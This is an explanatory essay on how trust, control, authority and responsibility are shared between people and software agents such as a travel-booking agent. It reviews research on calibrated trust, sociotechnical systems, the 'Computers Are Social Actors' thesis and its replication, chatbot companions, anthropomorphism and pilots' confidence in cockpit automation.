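# How trust and control are divided between people and software agents

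## What is being divided between people and software agents?

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone and chooses at least some of its own steps. Engineers and psychologists were studying how people share work with automatic systems in cockpits and industrial control rooms long before chatbots existed. The newest kind, the AI agent, runs on a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) and can use tools and act in other systems, for example by filling in a web form or paying a bill. When a program like this does part of a job, someone has to decide which steps it may take alone, which steps a person must check, and who has the final say if the two disagree. Researchers use *delegation* to mean handing over a task along with some discretion, and *principal* to mean the person the agent acts for.

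Dana, an employee, has to be in Lisbon for two days, and her company gives its staff an agent for booking travel. She can hand over the searching, in which case the agent collects flights and hotels and she reads through them. If she also hands over the choosing, the agent discards options she never sees. If she hands over the paying as well, money leaves the company's account, and someone would have to act to get it back.

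She can keep some powers too. Before the search she can set limits, such as a ceiling of €600 and no overnight connections. Before the payment she can insist on approving the itinerary, and afterwards she can cancel. Nearly any combination is possible. One agent may pay on its own within tight limits, while another has no limits but waits for her approval every time. Engineers often rank such arrangements by level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, but a single rank would not show which powers Dana has kept.

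### Control, authority and responsibility

Control is being able in practice to direct, check, stop or reverse what a machine does. Authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome. In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Beller, Flemisch and colleagues treat these as separate building blocks for designers, along with ability, which is what the person or machine can do.

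They are worth separating because each can shift while the others stay the same. Suppose an update makes the agent pay as soon as it finds a fare under €600. Dana still has authority, since company rules give her the final say over her own travel, but she has lost the control that went with it because the agent spends the money before she sees the flight. She can also have control without authority, because she knows the company card number and could buy herself a €2,000 seat this afternoon. Or suppose the company lets the agent book anything under €600 without asking. Authority over those trips has now moved to the software, but if it books the wrong week, the finance department will still want an explanation from Dana or from whoever bought the software.

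That last case differs from delegation between people. *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi, 2009) describes a basic form of delegation in which one party counts on another's action, and the other may not know it. Delegation in organisations usually also passes on power, resources and some of the duty. When a manager delegates travel bookings to an assistant, the assistant gets a budget and has to answer for it. A booking agent can receive the budget and the power to spend it, but only a person or a company can take on the duty to answer for it.

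Trust is an attitude towards a machine, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on what it does or says, whatever that attitude is. Dana may distrust the agent but rely on it because the company has closed its travel desk and she has no other way to book. She may also trust it completely but buy her train ticket herself because typing the instructions would take longer.

### Two definitions of trust

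Much of the research on trust in machines starts from research on trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a truster's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party, the trustee, in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control the trustee. The paper attributed this willingness partly to the truster's general inclination to trust and partly to three perceived qualities of the trustee. Ability is the set of skills that give the trustee influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trustee seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trustee sticks to principles the truster finds acceptable.

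Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a would-be mentor who is highly able and known to be honest but has no particular attachment to the junior employee. The employee might take career advice from this person but not confess a mistake to them. Trust also depends on the task, so a question about whether someone trusts another party has to specify what they would trust them to do. Dana might trust the agent to find a cheap fare but not to work out whether she needs a visa.

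Being willing to take a risk is different from taking one. In the 1995 model, a person compares their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. Dana can therefore let the agent buy a refundable €90 ticket but stop it from buying a non-refundable €900 one, without changing her opinion of it.

This definition of trust is hard to apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues limited it to parties that the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. A software booking agent falls somewhere between the rain and a colleague, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as such a party.

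*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) avoids this problem by defining trust more broadly, as an attitude. A person trusts an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The agent may be another person or a piece of automation that acts on the world for someone. Lee and See justify including automation partly with evidence that people respond socially to technology. *Machine Agency and its Implications on Trust* (Engen, 2016) reaches a similar position by considering the machine. Engen argues that a machine has no true personal agency because it lacks intentions, but that it can carry out its designers' intentions and serve as a proxy through which people act.

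Lee and See also placed trust earlier than Mayer did in the chain of events that leads a person to use a machine. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Mayer's willingness is close to an intention. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude because workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they intend and do. Usage data therefore measure reliance, and anyone who infers trust directly from them will confuse it with these other factors. Dana may have accepted 95% of the agent's suggestions because she trusts it, or because she makes her bookings at six on a Friday evening and has little time to check them.

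They then translated the three human qualities into kinds of information about a machine. Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how the automation works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose, which corresponds to benevolence, is why someone built the automation. For Dana, these would be the agent's record on past trips, how it ranks flights, and why the vendor built it.

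The match between purpose and benevolence is probably the weakest of the three. Lee and See define purpose by the designer's intent, and they expect users who know that intent to trust the automation to achieve it. This works well enough in a paper mill or a cockpit, where the designer and the operator mostly want the same thing. But a travel agent whose vendor earns commission from a hotel chain could do exactly what its designer intended and still put Dana in the wrong hotel. Its benevolence towards her would be doubtful even though its purpose was clear. She might not find out from its performance either, because every booking would go through without an error.

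### Calibrated trust

Trust helps when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how dependable the machine is at the task. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Overtrust, above the line, is trusting the machine more than its capability warrants, and undertrust, below the line, is trusting it less (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Overtrust can lead people to use a machine where they should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a malfunctioning navigation system took the ship off course and aground. Undertrust can lead people to reject a machine that would have helped, and Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Researchers don't all use the same terms. A systematic review by Mehrotra (2024) lists "warranted trust" and "justified trust" alongside "appropriate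 trust" and "trust calibration".

A person's trust can match a machine's average performance but be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Dana's trust has poor resolution if the agent gets nearly all direct flights right and botches a third of three-leg trips, but she trusts it only slightly less with the three-leg trips. Specificity is how well trust fits a particular part of the machine at a particular time. Dana's trust has high specificity if she distinguishes the agent's flight search from its hotel search and becomes more careful during a week of airline strikes, when its timetable data may be out of date.

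In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, reported by Lee and See, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though they say this needs further investigation. One condition of one experiment cannot establish that explanation, but it suggests that a person's general attitude to technology is a poor guide to how well they will monitor it.

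### Why trust and control trade off, and why they also support each other

Trust and control are partly substitutes because checking takes effort. If Dana repeats every search to check that the agent found the best fare, the agent has saved her no work. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking a risk on the other party, and they expect trust to replace supervision wherever direct observation becomes impractical.

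Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking an itinerary takes Dana ten minutes, which costs her employer €10, and catches every mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs €300. Checking is worthwhile if she expects more than one faulty booking in thirty, because the average loss from not checking is then more than €10 per booking. Below that rate, she does better not to check. If she also has the right to cancel cheaply, so that an uncaught mistake costs only €60, the break-even point rises to one faulty booking in six, and she can sensibly leave a much less dependable agent unchecked.

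The power to undo an action therefore makes delegation easier, and over time it can make trust easier too. In the terms of the 1995 model, the right to cancel first lowers the risk Dana perceives, without changing her trust in the agent. Because the risk seems lower, she lets the agent act. Its successes and failures then change her view of its ability, which raises or lowers her trust. Without the right to cancel, she might never have let the agent build a track record. But the right only helps if she notices a mistake before the right expires, so she still has to check the confirmation.

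Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) address this problem for autonomous systems in *Trust and control*. They accept that control excludes trust only on a narrow notion of trust. On a broader notion, control can raise or lower trust, depending on the circumstances. They also distinguish control that aims to prevent mistakes from control that aims to limit the damage after one. Dana's €600 ceiling is preventive, and her right to cancel is corrective.

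Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls can inhibit trust, because observers attribute good behaviour to the controls. If the company card declines every payment above €600, for example, this preventive control keeps Dana from learning whether the agent would have kept to the limit without it. They also describe how a closely watched employee may feel insulted and retaliate, which gives the supervisor a reason to watch more closely. Booking software has no obvious counterpart to this reaction, so supervision may harm trust in a machine less than findings about people suggest.

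Research on business partnerships offers some evidence that whether trust can replace control depends on the kind of control. Das and Teng argued in *Between Trust and Control* (1998) that a firm's confidence in a partner comes from two distinct sources, trust and control. Wasti tested their framework on a long-term supply agreement in the pharmaceutical industry in *Trust, Control, and Risk*. Trust complemented social control, which works through shared norms, but was a substitute for output control, which works by measuring results. Dana's checking of itineraries is output control, so if the finding carries over to software, she should do less of it as her trust grows. That is far from certain, since the parties to the agreement were companies.

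### Where the sociotechnical view came from

Dana's powers come partly from the software and partly from her employer's rules, the card issuer's refund terms and the habits of her office. A sociotechnical system consists of the people, technology, rules and organisation that together produce a result. It is a hybrid system when both people and software agents make decisions in it.

The idea comes from research on British coal mines that Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, carried out around 1950 for the Tavistock Institute, a research organisation in London. According to *Sociotechnical systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, their 1951 paper documented how mechanised "longwall" mining had disrupted the small, self-managing teams that used to organise work underground. The new method gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. Trist's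 *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) reports that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation and that absenteeism averaged 20%.

The 1951 paper left out what had excited its authors most, a new seam that Bamforth found when he went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Miners there worked with machinery in largely autonomous groups, swapping roles and shifts with minimal supervision. Absenteeism was low and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research and did not want the paper to mention the seam. According to Trist, the board feared losing power to such groups while it was trying to tighten managerial control.

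Better evidence came later from Durham, where autonomous groups of 40 to 50 men ran a longwall face. Trist reports that output was 25% higher than on a comparison face with the same conditions and equipment, and that accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. This was a field comparison by researchers who favoured the new arrangement, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. But both arrangements used the same machinery, which shows that the machinery had not dictated how people divided the work.

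Trist's colleague Fred Emery later turned this into a design principle called joint optimisation, under which designers should work out the social and technical parts together, because perfecting either one alone makes the whole perform worse. Akiyoshi (2022) argues similarly in *Trust in things* that, when it comes to trust in intelligent machines, it makes no sense to separate the technology from the organisation that uses it. Suppose two companies install Dana's booking agent with identical settings, including a human approval before every payment. A test of the software alone would not show that in one company each traveller approves her own trip and knows which week the meeting is, while in the other a manager approves forty trips at a time without knowing when the meetings are.

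## Do people treat software agents as social partners?

Lee and See included machines in their definition of trust partly because of experiments in which people behaved socially towards computers. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, did much of this work in the 1990s. According to their thesis, "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), when a computer gives cues like those people give each other, such as praise for a job well done, its users apply the social rules they would apply to a person.

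Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation for why people respond socially to computers. For most of human history, only living creatures, mainly other humans, showed rich social behaviour, so a brain that reacted immediately to social cues without checking their source was rarely wrong. Computers are too recent for the brain to have evolved a different response. If this is right, the reaction is automatic, and neither age nor experience with computers should weaken it. Reeves and Nass accepted this consequence, writing that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media".

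CASA is distinct from anthropomorphism, which in this literature means a conscious belief that something nonhuman has human characteristics. According to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), Reeves and Nass thought that such beliefs take effort to sustain and tend to lapse when people are tired or busy, whereas a social reaction requires no such belief. Dana, the employee with the booking agent, may type "thanks, that's perfect" and then sincerely tell a colleague that it's only a program. Her denial would not be evidence against CASA, because the thesis is about what she does. For the same reason, a questionnaire about whether chatbots have feelings is a poor test of CASA.

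In early experiments, people responded socially to computers in many ways. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, a 2026 study, lists politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotyping among these responses, all from people who knew they were using a computer. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a 2017 review, adds that users liked a computer better if it displayed praise for other computers than if it displayed praise for itself. They also cooperated more with a computer that shared their team colour than with one from the other team.

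Not everyone agrees that the social reaction comes first. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) describes an opposing theory by Levin and colleagues, in which people's first impulse is to draw a sharp line between humans and machines. They start to blur it only after more thought, for example when a robot does something unexpected. The two theories may be compatible, since Levin's concerns what people attribute to a robot and CASA concerns how they behave. But when Dana has no time to think, CASA suggests she would treat the agent more like a person, while Levin's theory suggests she would treat it more like a tool.

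### The politeness experiment and its replication

People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. In 1994 Nass and colleagues tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. A computer first showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, for instance that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. Participants then took a 12-question multiple-choice test that had no correct answers, although they thought it did. They were all told that they had got the same eight questions right, and with each result the program displayed praise for its own teaching, to make clear that a polite evaluation would be a positive one.

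The participants then made 21 ratings of the sessions on adjectives such as "competent", "fair" and "warm". Some did this at the computer that had taught them and others at an identical computer in the next room. The experimenters kept the machine as impersonal as they could. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

With ten people in each condition, the average score was 5.6 at the same computer and 4.5 at the other one. Scores also varied less at the same computer (a spread of 2.0 against 2.5). The experimenters took the smaller spread as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest answers differ more than polite ones. The participants were not naive about technology, since they were Stanford students who used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs.

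Heyselaar repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands in 2022, using the original scripts and 132 participants, and did not find the effect. The average score was 5.7 at both computers, and the spread of scores was nearly the same (2.2 and 2.1).

Heyselaar's results are strong evidence against an effect of the original size. Going by the published statistics, the 1994 gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. A gap that size would almost certainly have shown up among 132 people. Heyselaar's figures are hard to reconcile with a true difference much larger than a third of a standard deviation. A small politeness effect could still exist, and the original experiment, with ten people per group, may have overestimated it.

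Her own explanation is novelty. The Stanford students mostly used their computers for e-mail and word processing, so they weren't used to a machine that commented on their performance, but such machines were familiar by 2022. She cites research in which enthusiasm for a social machine wore off quickly. In one study, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another, people who talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time.

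She also sorts earlier experiments by how new their technology was. The CASA effect appeared with a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This sorting seems to be the weak point of her argument. Few people had used a chatbot in 2003, and most had still never talked to a robot in 2021, so it is hard to see what makes either of them old technology apart from the results. A proper test would have to measure how novel a machine is to each participant and how politely that person treats it. The only thing the replication varied was where people gave their ratings.

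Heyselaar names other possible causes. She could not get the model of computer used in the original experiment. People today are also used to devices that share data over the internet, so her participants may have assumed that the first computer would receive whatever they typed into the second. Walking to the next room would then have given them no privacy, and they would have been polite in both places.

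The scores fit this last possibility surprisingly well. Both groups scored close to the polite 5.6 of 1994, when they might have scored near the candid 4.5 if politeness had disappeared. The spread of opinion in both groups was also closer to the polite figure than to the candid one. Comparing raw scores across 28 years and two countries is risky, and perhaps the Dutch students just enjoyed the lesson more. Still, an experimenter could settle the matter fairly easily by using computers with no network connection and making sure that the participants know it.

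A later study, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but found one among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This makes it less likely that the 1994 result was a fluke, but counts against the claim that everyone responds this way. The proposed explanation is that familiarity has dulled younger people's reactions to social cues from computers. Familiarity would have to mean something like growing up with machines that talk back, rather than just time spent with computers, because a 47-year-old has usually spent more time with them than a 23-year-old. The network explanation also remains possible, since younger people may be quicker to assume that two computers share their data.

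### How people treat machine players

Being polite to a computer is free, but in economic games played for money, treating another player decently can lower a person's own earnings, and people often stop doing so when the other player is a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments on people and artificial players. People tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and they often managed to exploit the computers. Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with another person, and that dishonest people preferred to deal with the machine.

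These results don't refute CASA outright. A computer player has no use for money, so someone who keeps more of it may be acting sensibly and would still say "please" to the same computer. The games do show that people can tell computers from people and will treat them differently when they have a reason to. That matters when software acts for a person, because someone who cheats Dana's booking agent out of €50 has taken the money from her employer.

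Social cues can narrow the gap. In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe, people cooperated almost as much with agents that displayed emotions such as joy or sadness as with other people, and less with agents that didn't. So a machine's appearance can affect how people treat it even when money is at stake. Nass and Reeves would have predicted this, but their theory doesn't explain why people cooperate so much less with a faceless machine than with a person.

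People may also cooperate less with a machine because they expect little from it. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied this in a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left, and if it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. A fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20. A player who pays nothing while the others make up the difference keeps all 40.

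In one version, some of the six were software agents that earlier participants had programmed, chosen from groups that had reached the target. The human players did not know which of the others were agents, and they wrongly believed that the agents contributed less than people did. Mixed groups reached the target at about the same rate as all-human groups, in 11 of 16 games compared with 8 of 12. These are too few games to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, but the mistaken belief is a clear case of undertrust. Undertrust is a different problem from selfishness, because someone who underrates a machine might change their mind on seeing its record, but the record would give someone who simply doesn't mind cheating the machine no reason to change.

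### Degrees of agency

Nass and Reeves studied how people react to machines. The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer asked what a machine must do before it makes sense to say that it acts. Rammert's *Where the action is* (2008) sets out their model, which puts people, machines and programs on a single three-level scale of agency.

The lowest level is causality, where acting means making a difference to the world. A cash machine that pays out €500 acts in this sense just as much as a bank clerk who hands over five notes. The next level is contingency, which requires that the person or machine selected one option over others and could have acted differently. Weyer and Reineke (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, place autopilots and automatic bidders in electronic marketplaces at this level. The highest level is intentionality, where an action has an aim and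 a meaning. Each level also has degrees, so a program that picks from a fixed menu has less contingency than one that comes up with its own options.

People do not always act at the top of this scale. According to Rammert, only about 5% of what they do involves an intention they have reflected on, and most of the rest is routine. The 5% can only be a rough guess, but the general point is plausible, since a clerk who counts banknotes while thinking about something else is doing little that a machine couldn't do.

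Intentionality is the controversial level. Rammert proposes to study intention as something that observers attribute to people and machines alike, without claiming that a chess program literally wants to win. Weyer and Reineke give the example of a car with a braking assistant that stops for a child. A bystander cannot tell whether the driver or the assistant braked, and would probably assume, without being able to check, that the driver meant to stop. In Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's view, attributing intentions to drivers but not to braking assistants is just a habit, and it can change.

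Dana's agent clearly has causality, since it can spend money, and contingency, since it can pick one flight out of forty. Whether it "wanted to save the company money" depends on who is describing it. If intention is something people attribute to an agent, this offers a way around the difficulty with Mayer's definition of trust, which covers only parties that the truster perceives as having a will of their own. The agent would fit the definition for Dana once she starts to see it that way, but it might never fit for her colleague.

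Jackson and Williams are wary of definitions that depend so heavily on the observer. They discuss Pollini, who argues that people can turn dolls, axes and even homes into temporary social agents by imagining them as such. They reply that a robot can respond to people, unlike an axe. Under their own definition, which starts from behaviour, a social agent must be interactive, autonomous, adaptable and capable of actions that affirm or threaten someone's "face". This term from politeness theory means the image of themselves that people want others to respect. A booking agent that points out in front of Dana's manager that Dana has broken the travel rules again would probably qualify, whatever Dana believes about its inner life.

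Weyer and Reineke find Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale convincing as a way to describe hybrid systems, but they object that it takes the similarity of people and software agents for granted. They doubt that what sociologists know about human groups transfers easily to mixed ones, though putting people and agents on one scale, with neither privileged, can suggest that it does. They also note that the model contains no detailed account of how a person and a program interact. It provides no standard for deciding which mixtures are desirable either.

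The game experiments support Weyer and Reineke on this point. People may treat a computer worse than a person even when both make exactly the same moves and are therefore at the same level of contingency. Rammert could answer that he never said the two were alike in substance, and that how people treat each must be found out by observation. That seems fair, but a designer who knows an agent's level on the scale still doesn't know how people will behave towards it.

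### Chatbots and AI companions

The politeness experiment used a bare desktop computer that gave about as few social cues as possible. Chatbots built on large language models write "I", apologise and ask how someone's day went, so they give far more of the cues CASA depends on. A null result with the desktop computer is therefore weak evidence by itself about how people treat chatbots. Heyselaar nevertheless expects the effect to fade for chatbots too as they become ordinary, possibly within a generation.

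Other researchers have proposed a revision of CASA in which social behaviour towards machines changes form rather than disappearing. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, a 2026 study that describes the revision, people who spend a lot of time with such software gradually develop scripts (habitual ways of interacting) specific to it, which replace the scripts they learned with other people. Dana, for example, might treat the agent neither as a person nor quite as a tool. She might write "no, cheaper" to it at eleven at night, which she would never do to a human assistant, but also explain that she wants a quiet room because she slept badly last time.

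The politeness experiment can't distinguish this from Heyselaar's account, because both predict no difference between the two computers. A better test would follow the same users over months and record which social habits they drop or keep, and whether they develop any that they don't use with people. It would also have to count hostile behaviour, because people can treat something socially without treating it well. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a 2025 paper on AI assistants, points out that on the CASA view, swearing at an assistant is a different kind of act from swearing at a broken-down car, because the assistant can mimic human intelligence.

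Recent surveys show that people now commonly use chatbots for company. They choose to do this, whereas Nass and Reeves had an automatic reaction in mind, but it is closer to the everyday meaning of "social partner". In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

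Other surveys have produced very different percentages, partly because they asked about different things. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, but trying one once out of curiosity would count. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. Of the companion users in its survey, 30% had used the software to explore how to handle a legal issue and 11% to explore how to vote. In a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, covered in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most children said they used chatbots for help with homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious.

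Few of the young people in the Gallup survey seem to have replaced their friends with software. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, those with an AI companion most often rated the relationship as medium in quality, although ratings varied a lot. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends gave a high rating, compared with 12% in Poland. The researchers warned against comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, because people may expect different things from an AI companion. If people do have separate scripts for machines, such a difference in expectations would be likely, and a high rating may mean only that the companion is good compared with other AI friends.

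Respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. A separate study of young people, reported by the television station KEYT, looked at who becomes dependent on AI, a narrower group than those who use it for company. Feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to all predicted dependence, while loneliness and the number of friends barely did.

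If the finding about burdens holds up, AI companions may appeal to people partly because of the ways they fall short of human ones. A friend who listens for an hour may need the same in return next week, and someone who worries about being a burden will feel that obligation. Some people who confide in chatbots may be relying on the fact that a chatbot needs nothing in return, much as participants in the economic games exploited machines with apparently little hesitation.

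## Does treating an agent as a partner change trust and control?

The worry about friendly software is that people may trust it more and check it less, though saying "please" to a computer does no harm in itself. Suppose Dana's booking agent has a name, writes "I" and asks how her last trip went. She comes to see it as a colleague and trusts it more, so she accepts its suggestions with less checking, and eventually it books something she would have stopped if she had checked. A designer who makes an agent friendly may want users to see it as a colleague and trust it more, but not to check it less.

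Each step in this sequence needs different evidence. To show that social cues make people see a machine as a partner, an experimenter has to vary the cues and ask people how human-like the machine seems. A questionnaire can then measure whether they also trust it more, and much of the research goes no further. Measuring reliance requires a record of what people did, such as how often they changed an answer on a machine's advice. Even heavy reliance need not mean a loss of control, because Dana could accept every suggestion and still catch the one bad booking. Testing for a loss of control requires checking whether people notice a mistake and stop it.

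### Human-like chatbots

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the early steps. The researchers had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a 2024 OpenAI model, after telling them it was a language model. Some people got a chatbot with a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times, while others got one with a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or strictly factual.

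The version with both sets of human-like features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version with neither, a modest effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. The effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan. However, each country had only about 100 people per version, so the study would miss a real effect of average size more than a third of the time. The differences between countries are therefore much less certain than the overall result.

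Making chatbots more human-like did not consistently raise trust, and a design that raised it in one country could lower it in another. The experimenters measured trust with survey questions and with a Trust Game played for real money. In the usual form of this game, a player decides how much to give a partner, who receives a larger sum and can return some of it or keep it all. The game measures behaviour, but giving money to a chatbot is different from acting on its advice.

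Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured advice-taking directly. In their preregistered study (with the analysis planned publicly in advance), 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, which let the experimenters control it. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. They also rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states, such as planning and happiness.

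People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who said they trusted it more also took more of its advice, with a correlation of 0.41. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. If perceived consciousness affected advice-taking only through trust, in a simple linear way, the correlation between the two would be about 0.10, the product of the other two correlations. It was actually −0.10, which is too weak to establish a negative relationship but is strong evidence against a positive one.

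People who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent did tend to take more of its advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like features had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent a chatbot seemed. Together the two studies suggest that a name and an emoji could make Dana's agent seem more human without making her follow more of its suggestions. This is a guess, because Colombatto and colleagues did not vary what people believed about ChatGPT. A population quiz also gives people little reason to care whether an adviser is warm.

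Warmth may matter more when the subject is personal. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what the other person thinks) predicted both trust and perceived human-likeness, while competence predicted only trust. These effects were stronger for topics such as relationship advice. The study measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice.

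Presenting an AI as having values, one form of human-like framing, seems to reduce people's reliance on it in writing tasks (*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 2026). One possible reason is that the assistant's values might conflict with what the writer wants from the text.

### What Weyer's airline pilots thought

Airline pilots work with automation regularly, so novelty is unlikely to explain their views of it. Johannes Weyer, one of the two sociologists who criticised the three-level scale of agency, surveyed pilots about their confidence in "hybrid collaboration", meaning people and automation flying the aircraft together. He published the results in a working paper, *Can pilots still fly?* (2015), and a journal article, *Confidence in hybrid collaboration* (2016). According to both abstracts, confidence was rather high and depended mostly on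 whether pilots saw people and automation as equals and whether they thought roles and skills in the cockpit had changed.

A later book, *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit* (Weyer, 2017), gives details of the survey. A pilots' association and a research network for pilot training distributed the online questionnaire in the summer of 2008, so the data were seven years old when the working paper appeared. Of 278 completed forms, 199 were usable. About three quarters of the pilots flew for Lufthansa or Eurowings, and on average they had more than 7,000 hours of flying experience.

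The pilots' average confidence was 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were divided over whether automation was an equal partner, with an average of 3.54. Weyer then used a regression to estimate how each factor related to confidence with the others held constant. Pilots who scored one standard deviation higher on equality scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on confidence. Perceived change in roles had a stronger association, at 0.37. Together, the factors accounted for 31% of the variation in confidence. How complex the pilots found their aircraft made no measurable difference, which surprised Weyer.

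The confidence scale probably did not measure trust. Its six statements included "pilots are increasingly becoming system managers" and "flying today is mostly based on routines" (in translation), and a pilot could agree with both while resenting the situation. Another, about feeling unprotected without technical support, sounds more like dependence. Part of the strongest result, 0.37, may also come from asking nearly the same thing twice, since someone who agrees that pilots are becoming system managers has more or less said that roles have changed.

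Even with a better scale, a survey taken at one time couldn't show which attitude causes which. Pilots who see automation as an equal may come to trust it, but pilots who have had good experiences with it may also start to see it as an equal. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a paper from about 1999, describes pilots' attitudes as both a consequence of their experience in the cockpit and a cause of how they act there.

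A third factor could also produce both attitudes. Pilots of regional jets had more confidence than the other pilots, saw more equality and had noticed more change in their roles. Weyer attributes this to their more frequent takeoffs and landings, which give them more practice working with the automation. His regression controlled for long-haul flying and for whether a pilot flew a Boeing, but it did not separate regional jets from Airbus aircraft. Some of the apparent effect of equality may therefore come from the kind of flying these pilots do. An airline could test this by randomly assigning pilots to training that presents automation as either a partner or a tool, then recording when they take over in a simulator.

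Pilots could see the automation as an equal and still want to keep their authority. Nearly all of them thought a human should always have the last word, with an average score of 5.75 out of 6. Weyer had expected those who insisted on this most to have less confidence, but found no significant relationship. The survey was unlikely to detect one, because almost everyone scored near the top of the scale. Pilots who discussed the results with him saw no conflict between claiming the final decision and temporarily waiving it to work with the automation on equal terms.

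### Experiments on team framing and robot behaviour

Experiments can avoid the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning the description of the machine each person hears. In a preregistered study, *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir asked 1,208 people how safe they would feel in an airliner landing at night in fog. They told some that a human pilot was landing the aircraft, some that an autopilot was, and some that the two were working as a team. People felt safer with the team than with the autopilot alone. The coefficient linking the team description to felt safety was a modest 0.226.

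Wynns and Amir traced the effect to what people thought of the human pilot. Those who read about a team worried less that the pilot would be inattentive. The description may therefore have raised trust in the pilot watching the machine rather than in the machine. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, warns that trust in the AI, in human teammates, in the mixed team and in the organisation using it may affect one another, but a measurement of one cannot replace measurements of the others.

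The experiment did not measure reliance either, and passengers have no controls to hand over. It is useful in practice for correcting undertrust. Wynns and Amir found that passengers are most averse to autopilots at night and in poor visibility, when autopilots have proven safety advantages.

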